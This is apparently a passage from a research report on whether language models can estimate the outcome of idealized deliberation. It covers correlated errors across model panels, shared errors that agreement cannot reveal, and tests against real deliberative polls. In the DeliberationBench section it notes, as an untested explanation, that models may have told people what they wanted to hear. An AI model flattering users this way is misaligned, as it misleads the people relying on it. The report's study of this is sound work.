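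Other studies give slightly higher numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check the labels of products sold online.

| Study | Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
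| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and argues that no weighting of their votes could yield a third. Two effective votes are still better than one, and the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

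The effective number can also make a panel look better than it is. Correlation measures how errors vary around their average from question to question, so it misses any error that is the same on every question. If all the models overestimated support by 20 points on every question and their other errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the formula would count every model as independent. Their combined estimates would still be 20 points too high on average.

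The effective number also doesn't measure how reliable a unanimous answer is. In the earlier example, where models share an answer on 10 percent of questions and otherwise err independently, the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.1. Twenty such models have an effective number of 6.9, but their unanimous answer is no more reliable than one model's.

Averaging over models, like averaging over wordings, removes much more noise than bias. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 but whose noise is independent. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but reduces the bias only as much as averaging 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

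### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest form of the problem, in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. They define false agreement as both models accepting a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and these errors correlate at ρ, then

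false agreement = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the increase from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 4 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 points, for a total of 9.8 percent. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total to 8.2 percent. Keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent lowers the total to 6.8 percent, so in this example a moderate gain in accuracy helps more than a moderate gain in independence.

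Calculating these rates requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed that testers can still learn something without one by extending the test for contradictions in a single model to two models. They gave both models complement pairs, such as one statement that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. A model that accepts both statements has accepted a false one, so if both models do this, they have accepted the same false statement. The tester doesn't need to know which statement is false. The proportion of pairs for which both models accept both statements is therefore a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

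In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, so the tester can see the contradiction. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so the tester sees no contradiction. The tester can therefore establish only that false agreement is at least 6 percent, while the actual rate is 10 percent.

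A tester cannot find the missing four by analyzing the answers alone. Suppose both models accept the statement "a majority of the deliberators would approve the charge" and reject "no majority would approve it". Both models are right if the first statement is true and wrong if it is false, but their recorded answers are the same either way. This holds for every such pair in the test. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from the floor to the rate at which both models accept the same statement. To narrow that range, a tester has to assume something about the truth, as the label-free accuracy formulas do when they assume independent errors.

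The researchers applied the test to 15 models with publicly available weights, using claims with known answers. When the models answered in ordinary text, and after an adjustment for their tendency to say "yes", the floor accounted for 30 to 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the set of claims. On three of the sets, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, compared with a minimum of 2 to 11 percent from the floor alone.

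They also tried reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. This reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. It did so because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were no less correlated than those of the text answers. The probes had also learned to treat complement pairs consistently, and on three sets of claims the floor accounted for only 5 to 39 percent of their false agreement. Two estimators that never contradicted themselves would have a floor of zero, however often they were wrong together. Training estimators to be consistent therefore makes this check less useful.

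### An error that every model shares

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Gun (2026) proves this in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* by splitting each answer into the true answer (t), the error common to all the models (c) and the error specific to that model (e). Model 1 then answers t + c + e1, and model 2 answers t + c + e2. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels t and c, leaving e1 − e2.

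Suppose three models estimate support for the charge after idealized deliberation:

| | True support | Common error | Specific errors | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 45 | 25 | −1, 0, 2 | 69, 70, 72 |
| Second case | 70 | 0 | −1, 0, 2 | 69, 70, 72 |

The answers span 3 points in both cases, and every other measure of how far the models differ is also the same in both. Gun proves the same result for yes-or-no answers, where a common error reverses every model's answer. Afrin and Shihab prove a broader version for numerical scores. Adding any amount to the true values and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no one can work out the common error even from a complete record of the scores.

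Gun also found the effect in practice. Four models searched 15,600 companies' annual reports for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. At first, Gun counted only limits found in the main text of a report. Counting attached loan documents as well raised the proportion of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. Leaving out the attachments had made all four models miss the same limits, and comparing how often they agreed would hardly have revealed the error.

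Gun then had two more capable models read a sample of the reports in full. Among 220 reports in which all four original models had found nothing, the two models found a limit in 16. All 16 errors came from rules that the four original models shared, such as the rule for which passages they received. Gun estimated that about 5 percent of the unanimous negative answers were wrong, whereas a method like Dawid and Skene's, which estimates accuracy without labels, gave each answer a less than 0.01 percent chance of being wrong.

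The second group of models could correct the first because the reports stated the limits that the first group had left out. No document states what an idealized deliberation would conclude, so models can't check estimates of that conclusion in this way.

### Simulated opinion in twelve countries

Of these studies, *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) is the closest to the problem of estimating deliberation, since it simulated human opinion. Six models from four families answered 60 international survey questions as if they were randomly chosen residents of 12 countries. The models answered each question many times, which gave an estimate of the percentage of residents who would choose each option. Zerhoudi averaged the six models' estimates and compared the average with real survey results.

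The estimates were poor, with an average error of about 20 percentage points. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The more useful result is how the errors divided:

| Part of the error | Share of error variance | Does it make the models disagree? | Does it cancel when two countries are compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
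| Shared by all six models and the same in every country | about 37% | No | Yes |
| Shared by all six models but different between countries | 21% | No | No |
| Specific to one model | 42% | Yes | No |

In total, the models shared 58 percent of their error variance. Disagreement among the models predicted errors in comparisons between countries about as well with one model from each family as with all six.

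Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement could identify bad estimates, meaning those more than 10 points from the survey result. The test used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen good one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Disagreement scored 0.71 for estimates of the level of support in one country and 0.87 for estimates of the difference between two countries.

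Shared error explains why models can agree on wrong levels but still estimate differences correctly. Suppose true support for a policy is 40 percent in France and 30 percent in Japan, and all six models overestimate it by 20 points in both countries. They all answer 60 and 50 percent, so they agree completely on two badly wrong levels. But their estimate of the difference, 10 points, is exactly right because the shared error cancels. The errors that remain in such comparisons come more from the models' individual mistakes, which make them disagree.

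Agreement was far from enough, even for differences. Among the comparisons that the survey data could settle, 63.7 percent were bad. After Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, as if sending them to human respondents, 54.8 percent of the rest were still bad.

A user could use this cancellation by asking how two groups would differ after idealized deliberation, if the models' error is likely to be the same for both. It would not help in estimating how far deliberation would change opinion. Suppose support for the charge is 70 percent today and would be 45 percent after deliberation. If every model gives 70 percent for both figures, all their estimates show no change. The first figure is correct and the second is 25 points too high, so the error does not cancel.

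### Correcting estimates with known answers

Known answers from some countries can reduce the error in models' estimates for others. For each question and option, Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error in seven of the countries, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Using corrections taken from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on using the right question's correction. The method reduced the error by 12.3 points in the third of questions whose errors varied least between countries, and by 1.9 points in the third whose errors varied most.

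The correction subtracted the same number from all six answers, so it didn't change how much the models disagreed. A user looking only at disagreement would not have noticed the improvement.

This method requires at least one group whose true result is known, and no such group exists for idealized deliberation. A developer could correct the models with survey results instead, but that would remove only errors about present opinion. If the models are accurate about present opinion but wrong about how argument would change it, the correction would be close to zero and the error would remain.

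If human experts' predictions of the deliberation are used as a reference, the experts could share the models' bias, for example by staying too close to present opinion. Sunkavalli (2026) examines this problem for panels of AI judges in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*. The method estimates how far an outside reference shares the judges' errors, but it requires at least two references and strong assumptions about the structure of the errors. It does not detect a bias that affects judges and references equally, and counts that bias as part of the quality being measured. Sunkavalli also built a test of whether the assumptions hold, and both of the real panels tested failed it.

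### Making models more independent

The simplest way to seek independence is to use models from different companies or families. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how much this helps on reasoning problems, and two of the studies already described made similar comparisons.

| Study | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
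| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Correlation was lower between families in every row, but never close to zero. Gorbett and colleagues also found little practical gain from pairing models across families. With the first type of probe, false agreement was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent between them. With the second, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent between them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so family is a poor guide to which two models make a good pair. The Fermi estimation study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Manrique and colleagues found that similarity between models depended more on ability than on company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's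 than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Comparing answers from different models is still a much better check than comparing repeated answers from one model. In Liu's experiments, the errors in one model's repeated answers correlated at 0.68. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a vote among four models was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a vote among 32 answers from one model. On 60 AIME problems, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer.

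Models that get a mathematics problem wrong usually give different wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions allow fewer wrong answers, so models that err are more likely to agree. The four models all chose the same wrong answer on 3 percent of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options. When all four agreed on a science question, they were right only 77 percent of the time. Liu traced the shared science errors to conventions that every model followed, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. When models estimate what idealized deliberation would conclude, they could similarly all default to the result of a well-known poll.

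Whether AI models share errors may depend more on how their training differed than on their brand. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues on groups of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Groups whose members already differed before their final stage of training were more useful than those whose members differed only in that stage, but every member still shared some failures.

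Another option is to choose models that work out their answers in different ways, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 703 pairs of models, scoring each pair on how differently the two seem to produce their answers. The score is related to how often a pair fails together. But more than half of the score's variation comes from traits of single models, such as ability and response length, and the strength of the relation depends on how the analysis separates those traits from real differences between the two models. The comparison used existing models, so it doesn't show that making a model reason differently would make its errors more independent.

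None of these studies trained models on text from separate periods or languages. *Clash of Languages* provides some indirect evidence about language, since the language of the prompt strongly affected political answers. When the question is about one specified group, such differences must come from errors. Averaging across languages would cancel some of these errors, but any bias found in all the languages would remain.

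A model trained only on text from before road charges became controversial could not repeat today's opinion of them. But it would also lack facts that the deliberators would have, and the resulting errors could increase false agreement between models. Under the formula for false agreement, two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, falsely agree on 9.8 percent of those claims. If separate training removed the correlation but raised both error rates to 35 percent, they would falsely agree on 12.3 percent.

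Some questions are also harder for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The model's accuracy and the difficulty of judging each teammate were enough to predict that all three would be wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removes errors specific to one model, but not errors that arise because a question is hard for all of them.

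The clearest success came from giving models different information. Gun's second group of readers saw the full reports and answered the question directly, without the rules that had misled the first four models, and so found what those models had missed. Developers could try something similar with deliberation. One estimator could work from survey data, another from the arguments on each side without any mention of current opinion, and a third from records of how people changed their minds on other issues. These estimators would have fewer reasons to make the same mistake. Developers would have to test them on questions with known answers to measure whether their errors are more independent. Even then, three estimators that make different mistakes about survey results might make the same mistake about unlimited deliberation.

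## How AI estimates compare with real deliberative polls

Tests of consistency, stability and agreement compare an AI's answers only with other AI answers. The recorded results of real deliberations offer an outside comparison, though an imperfect one, because no real deliberation is ideal and a short one may not move opinion towards the ideal result. But if an AI can't predict how a weekend of discussion changes opinion, people have little reason to trust its estimate of what unlimited discussion would do.

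Deliberative polls suit this comparison especially well, because their organizers measure opinion both before and after the discussion.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a population would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it in depth. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

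1. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.
2. The organizers survey a random sample of the population before showing them any of the materials.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators cover the arguments on each side without revealing their own views.
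4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts with opposing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
5. The participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't vote or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Where possible, a control group also completes the surveys given before and after deliberation, but doesn't receive the briefing or join the discussions. Its answers show how much opinion would have changed without them.

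In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll named America in One Room. All but three completed it, and another 844 people served as the control group. In groups of about 13, the participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). These are some of the average ratings before and after the weekend:

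| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

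The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. The control group's opinions hardly changed, so outside events are unlikely to explain a shift this large.

Democrats and Republicans were extremely divided on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average ratings moved closer together on 22 of those. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for major investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, average support fell slightly in both parties and the gap widened. So an estimator can't predict every result by assuming that the two parties will move closer together.

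Averages can also hide individual changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants changed their positions relative to one another instead of simply shifting together. If some people move towards a proposal as much as others move away from it, the average stays the same.

### Starting opinion, change and final opinion

An AI's estimate could match the opinions people bring to a deliberative poll, the change in those opinions, or the opinions people leave with. The errors in these estimates are related:

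error in final opinion = error in starting opinion + error in change

An estimator's errors about the starting opinion and the change can cancel, so it can be right about the final opinion while being wrong about both. It can also predict the change perfectly and still get the final opinion wrong if it is wrong about the starting opinion. For an idealized deliberation, a survey can measure the starting opinion, so people need the AI to estimate the change.

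Matching people's opinions is weak evidence that a model can predict how those opinions change. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three older models simulate the 59,508 participants, from 62 countries, in an experiment that tested 11 interventions meant to influence attitudes and behaviour towards climate change. For comparison, they fitted simple regressions to the human data. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points, almost as good as the regressions' 23 to 24. But the models' predictions of an intervention's average effect were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

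Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of just 0.10. Li and Ji also looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. That prompt made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Adjusting an estimator to match present opinion could therefore make its predictions of change worse.

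### Six models and the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated the poll with six language models. For each model, they built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors.

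The agents first chose between resuming and halting construction, then chose again after reading a short summary of each side's arguments. They made a final choice after discussions in 83 groups of six, in which each agent spoke once in each of three rounds. The researchers compared the results with surveys of the panel taken before it received information, after it had received presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation. The table shows support for resuming construction as a percentage of those who chose a side.

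| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent, compared with 57 percent in the panel. The information raised support slightly in the panel but lowered it in five of the six models. After the discussion, a majority of agents in every model wanted to halt construction, while 59.2 percent of the panel wanted to resume it.

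Splitting each model's final error into its two parts gives the following, in percentage points:

| | Error in starting opinion | Error in overall change | Error in final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | −10.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | +12.5 | −26.7 | −14.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −13.8 | +3.7 | −10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | −28.3 | −0.3 | −28.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | −5.6 | −16.7 | −22.3 |
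| Qwen-3.8-flash | +32.0 | −48.2 | −16.2 |

DeepSeek-V4.1 got the overall change almost exactly right, partly by luck, since the support it predicted rose too much after the information and then fell during the discussion. Its final estimate was still the worst of the six because its starting estimate was 28 points too low. Qwen-3.8-flash had the largest errors in both starting opinion and change, but they were in opposite directions, so its final estimate was better than DeepSeek's. A tester who looked only at final opinions would have preferred Qwen to DeepSeek, even though Qwen was much worse at predicting change.

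The models' estimates moved closer together during the simulation but did not become more accurate. At the start, the six estimates spanned 60 points, but their average was 54.8 percent, about 2 points below the panel's. After the simulated discussion, the estimates were within 19 points of one another and all favoured halting, but their average was 41.5 percent, almost 18 points too low. The typical model's error was about 17 points at the start and 18 at the end, but the final errors were all in the same direction, so they no longer cancelled out in the average.

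A prediction that discussion would not change support at all would have been more accurate than every simulation of the discussion stage. The panel's support went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent during the three-day session, so that prediction would have been off by 0.1 points. The simulated discussions changed support by between 2 and 18 points.

A single poll with almost no net change is a poor test of whether a model can predict large changes. A model that predicted no change in America in One Room would have missed the 31-point fall in Republican support for admitting fewer refugees.

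The Shin-Kori panel's apparent stability also depends on leaving out undecided people, who made up 35.8 percent of the panel at the first survey and 3.3 percent at the last. Among the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting it from about 28 to 39 percent. The balance between the two sides was stable mainly because undecided people split in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

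The models were better at comparing groups than at estimating their levels of support. In 21 pairs of groups, such as supporters of different parties, the groups' real initial opinions differed by more than five points. The agents identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of these pairs, depending on the model, but their estimates for individual groups were off by an average of 10 to 32 points. They may not compare groups as well on other issues. Jang and colleagues also tested agents on eight questions about environmental and family policy, using profiles that didn't mention party. None of the six models got the direction right in a majority of 110 comparisons between groups.

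Unlike the real discussion, the simulated one had no experts, question sessions or moderators, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore show that this way of simulating deliberation failed, but not that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail with reasoning and a fuller procedure.

### What the simulated discussion contributed

If the agents changed their minds because of the discussion, they should have behaved differently when they couldn't see one another's speeches. Jang and colleagues tested this with a control they call a sealed monologue. The same agents gave the same number of speeches, but each saw only its own earlier ones.

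In four of the six models, support for resuming construction after the monologues was within 3 points of its level after the discussion. In the other two, the differences were about 6 and 9 points. Most of the change therefore didn't require exchanging arguments. The eight other policy questions gave a similar result. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides in discussions, compared with 39 to 44 percent in monologues. Hearing other agents had a small effect on the outcome in individual groups.

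The opinions a group started with also often had little effect on the outcome. For GPT-6-sol, the researchers compared groups that began unanimously on one side, evenly split, or unanimously on the other. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended with similar majorities, usually on the side that most of the model's agents had chosen in the initial survey. This suggests that the agents moved towards an answer the model already tended to give, as in the evidence cited by *The Deliberative Deficit*.

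Jang and colleagues also reminded each agent how the real person it represented had answered the first Shin-Kori survey. This brought the final result closer to the panel's in every model, with support for resuming construction between 43 and 54 percent, but mainly because agents took the side they were given. Among agents whose own answer had differed from the reminder, 88 to 100 percent ended on the side it named, depending on the model. The method helped because the panel's final opinion was close to its starting opinion. On an issue where deliberation changes many people's minds, it would mostly reproduce the opinions people started with.

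The agents also gave much more weight to views attributed to them than to views attributed to others. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the agent had said earlier, 81 to 93 percent of agents switched to the side it supported, compared with 10 to 57 percent when the same argument was attributed to another participant. In every model, attributing the argument to another participant made it less effective than naming no source.

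Scoring the quality of the discussions would not have revealed these problems. In the discussions of environmental and family policy, two AI judges scored how well the agents justified their views, respected others and responded to earlier points. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well on all three measures as groups in which about half the agents did. The monologues also scored at least as well as the discussions on justification and respect.

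Tests on shorter discussions have found related failures. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded the private opinions of 2,788 Americans before and after they discussed one of 107 topics in groups of four, with each person having a short online conversation with each of the other three. When seven language models simulated the participants, opinions in the simulated groups converged much more than in the real ones. Training three smaller models on the human conversations reduced this excessive agreement, even on topics that were not in the training data, but the models' opinions still changed differently from people's. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found systematic differences between 341 participants in a study of changing political beliefs and the models simulating them.

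### Models that already know the result

Published polls are risky tests because their results may be in a model's training data, a problem known as leakage. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended, all six gave the correct answer, which was to resume construction. If a simulation had produced the right majority, the researchers could not have told whether it had modelled the deliberation or reproduced a result from its training data.

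To see whether this knowledge affected the simulations, they replaced "Shin-Kori units 5 and 6" with the fictional "Garam units 1 and 2", and removed the date and several place names. No model's final result came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three models' results moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming construction fell from 45 to 19 percent.

Leakage therefore doesn't explain why the simulations were wrong. For three models, the real name may even have made the results look better. However, a model might still have recognized the case, because the summaries kept details such as the 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju and the nearby Yangsan fault. This possibility would be a more serious weakness if the simulations had succeeded, because their success could have come from memory.

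Leakage also affects tests based on America in One Room, whose main results appeared in 2021. A recent model may reproduce those results because they were in its training data. A failure to reproduce them is still informative, because exposure to the answer should have made the task easier.

### Reversed reactions to a balanced briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room to test how models change their answers after reading new information. Their procedure has four phases:

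1. Ask people and simulated participants the same questions.
2. Give both groups the same balanced briefing.
3. Ask the questions again.
4. Compare the changes.

Each result falls into one of four categories. A match is a change in the same direction as people's and of similar size. An overshoot is in the right direction but too large, a reversal is in the wrong direction, and rigidity means almost no change.

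The researchers built profiles of the 526 participants from 13 characteristics, such as age, party and income. They tested GPT-5.1 with all the profiles and 72 questions, and four other models on smaller sets. The clearest failures came on five statements about people in the other party. Four were criticisms, such as "They are not thinking clearly", so a negative change generally means less hostility. These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 10:

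| | Average change | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

The answers of GPT-5.1's simulated participants moved in the opposite direction from real people's on four of the five statements about the other party and on 12 of 47 policy questions. On average, its simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents all became more hostile, while their real counterparts became less hostile. A government that relied on this model might conclude that balanced information makes partisans angrier with one another.

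The size of the overshoots is less certain. Wali and Tayyab report that three models changed five to seven times as much as people did, but the human average of −0.21 combines four criticisms of people in the other party with a fifth statement, that they have good reasons for their views, although there are better ones on the other side. Participants' agreement with the fifth statement rose by 1.01 points, which is a friendlier attitude but offsets part of the fall in their agreement with the criticisms. On the four criticisms alone, people's average change was −0.52 and Gemini's was −1.67, so Gemini changed about three times as much as people did, rather than more than six times. GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction from people, with an average change of +0.65 on the same four statements.

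Like the sealed monologue, one of Wali and Tayyab's controls suggests that some of the models' changes had little to do with the arguments. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both changed their answers about the other party by an average of −0.75, a larger change than real participants showed after a weekend of political discussion.

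The researchers also rewrote the five statements to name a party. GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more critical of the other party and much less critical of their own. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. That explanation fits GPT-5.1 fairly well but seems to fit Gemini badly. Gemini's partisans became slightly less critical of the other party and more critical of their own, the opposite of the usual stereotype.

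The real participants had a full weekend of discussion and expert panels, while most of the simulated ones only read a briefing. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier experiments found little or no change of opinion among people who received only information. DeepSeek's average change of nearly zero could therefore be about right for people who only read the briefing. A fairer comparison would need a group of real people who did the same.

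DeepSeek's individual answers are harder to defend as predictions of what people would say after the full weekend. On the statements about the other party, participants' answers rose or fell by about 2 points on average, though most of these changes cancelled out. About a quarter of the participants' answers changed by less than a point, compared with 97 percent of DeepSeek's.

When Wali and Tayyab added responses from other simulated participants, GPT-5.1 reversed on one of the five statements instead of four. But the same addition almost tripled Gemini's overshoot. Simulated discussion that improves one model may therefore not improve another.

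### AI conversations with real people

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI change people's opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting, energy or the design of AI chatbots. Together, the topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Participants rated the proposals on their topic, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again.

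Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

Among people who discussed their topic, proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more support after the AI conversations. This correlation was statistically significant for both the questions about American politics and those about chatbots, but not among people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

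The AI conversations did not reduce political polarization as deliberative polls had. On the same proposals, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinions shrank in the polls but grew slightly after the AI conversations, although this growth did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than participants with opposing views would have, but they did not test this explanation.

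DeliberationBench measures how AI influences people, not how well it predicts what they will conclude. A model could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving them similar facts, even if it would be badly wrong when asked to forecast the poll's result. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes in opinion were. It would have been the same if the AI conversations had changed every opinion three times as much.

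The results give some reason to think that these models moved opinions on the 65 proposals in broadly the same direction as balanced discussion. They also suggest a way to collect better evidence for an estimator. A developer could have real people discuss a question with an AI and measure their opinions before and after, instead of asking an AI to imagine how people would react to arguments. This would be a cheap form of partial deliberation. But these conversations lasted only about ten minutes on average, and the result on polarization shows that they can't simply replace discussion between people who disagree.

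### Asking for a prediction directly

All the estimates of deliberative polls described so far come from simulated participants. A developer could instead give a model the details of a poll and ask it to predict the final result. No published study appears to have tested this on deliberative polls whose results the model could not have known.

The closest evidence comes from other social science experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes 2024 research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of experimental effects, including effects from unpublished studies, in many cases more reliably than human experts. This is a good reason to try direct prediction, although the effects of a weekend of discussion are probably harder to predict than most experimental results, because each group hears different arguments.

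The main requirement is to prevent leakage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating simulations, says that researchers must train their own models, use models with open training data, or study only events they can verify happened after the training data ends. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used open models that don't change after release and have documented training cutoffs. For deliberative polls, the safest approach is to record the predictions before the final survey and give the model no internet access.

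The model should receive the briefing materials, the questionnaire, a description of the procedure and the results of the first survey. It would then predict the average rating of each proposal after deliberation. With the first results, the model doesn't have to estimate starting opinion, so the test measures only how well it predicts change. A second version without those results would show how much the model depends on them.

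Predicting no change is the natural minimum standard, as the Shin-Kori poll shows. A simple score compares the model's squared errors, added up over all the proposals, with those of predicting no change:

score = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error of predicting no change)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does only as well as predicting no change scores 0. Suppose support for three proposals changes by +10, −6 and 0 points, and a model predicts +6, −2 and +3. Its squared errors add up to 16 + 16 + 9 = 41. Predicting no change gives 100 + 36 + 0 = 136, so the model scores 1 − 41/136, or about 0.70. The squared errors should be added up across proposals before dividing, because otherwise a single proposal on which opinion barely changed can produce a very large negative score.

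Beating zero would be a modest achievement, so the researchers should also compare the model with human experts and with simple rules drawn from earlier polls, such as assuming that each party moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the other. If a rule like that does as well as the model, the model's success doesn't show that it can predict how people respond to particular arguments.

Testing AI estimates would take more than one poll. With 500 participants and support near 60 percent, sampling error can easily move the result by 4 points, so even a perfect estimate of what the whole population would conclude would often differ from the poll result by a few points. Ratings of 47 proposals discussed in one weekend are also not independent tests, since the same people rate all of them after the same event. But new polls are becoming easier to hold. In 2021, almost 1,000 Americans took part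 in a deliberative poll on climate and energy through online video discussions with an automated moderator.

Researchers could also ask the model to predict the final answers of the control group, whose members answer both surveys without deliberating. In America in One Room, the control group's opinions hardly changed. If the model predicts the same change for the control group as for the participants, it is not predicting the effect of deliberation, even if its figures for the participants are right.

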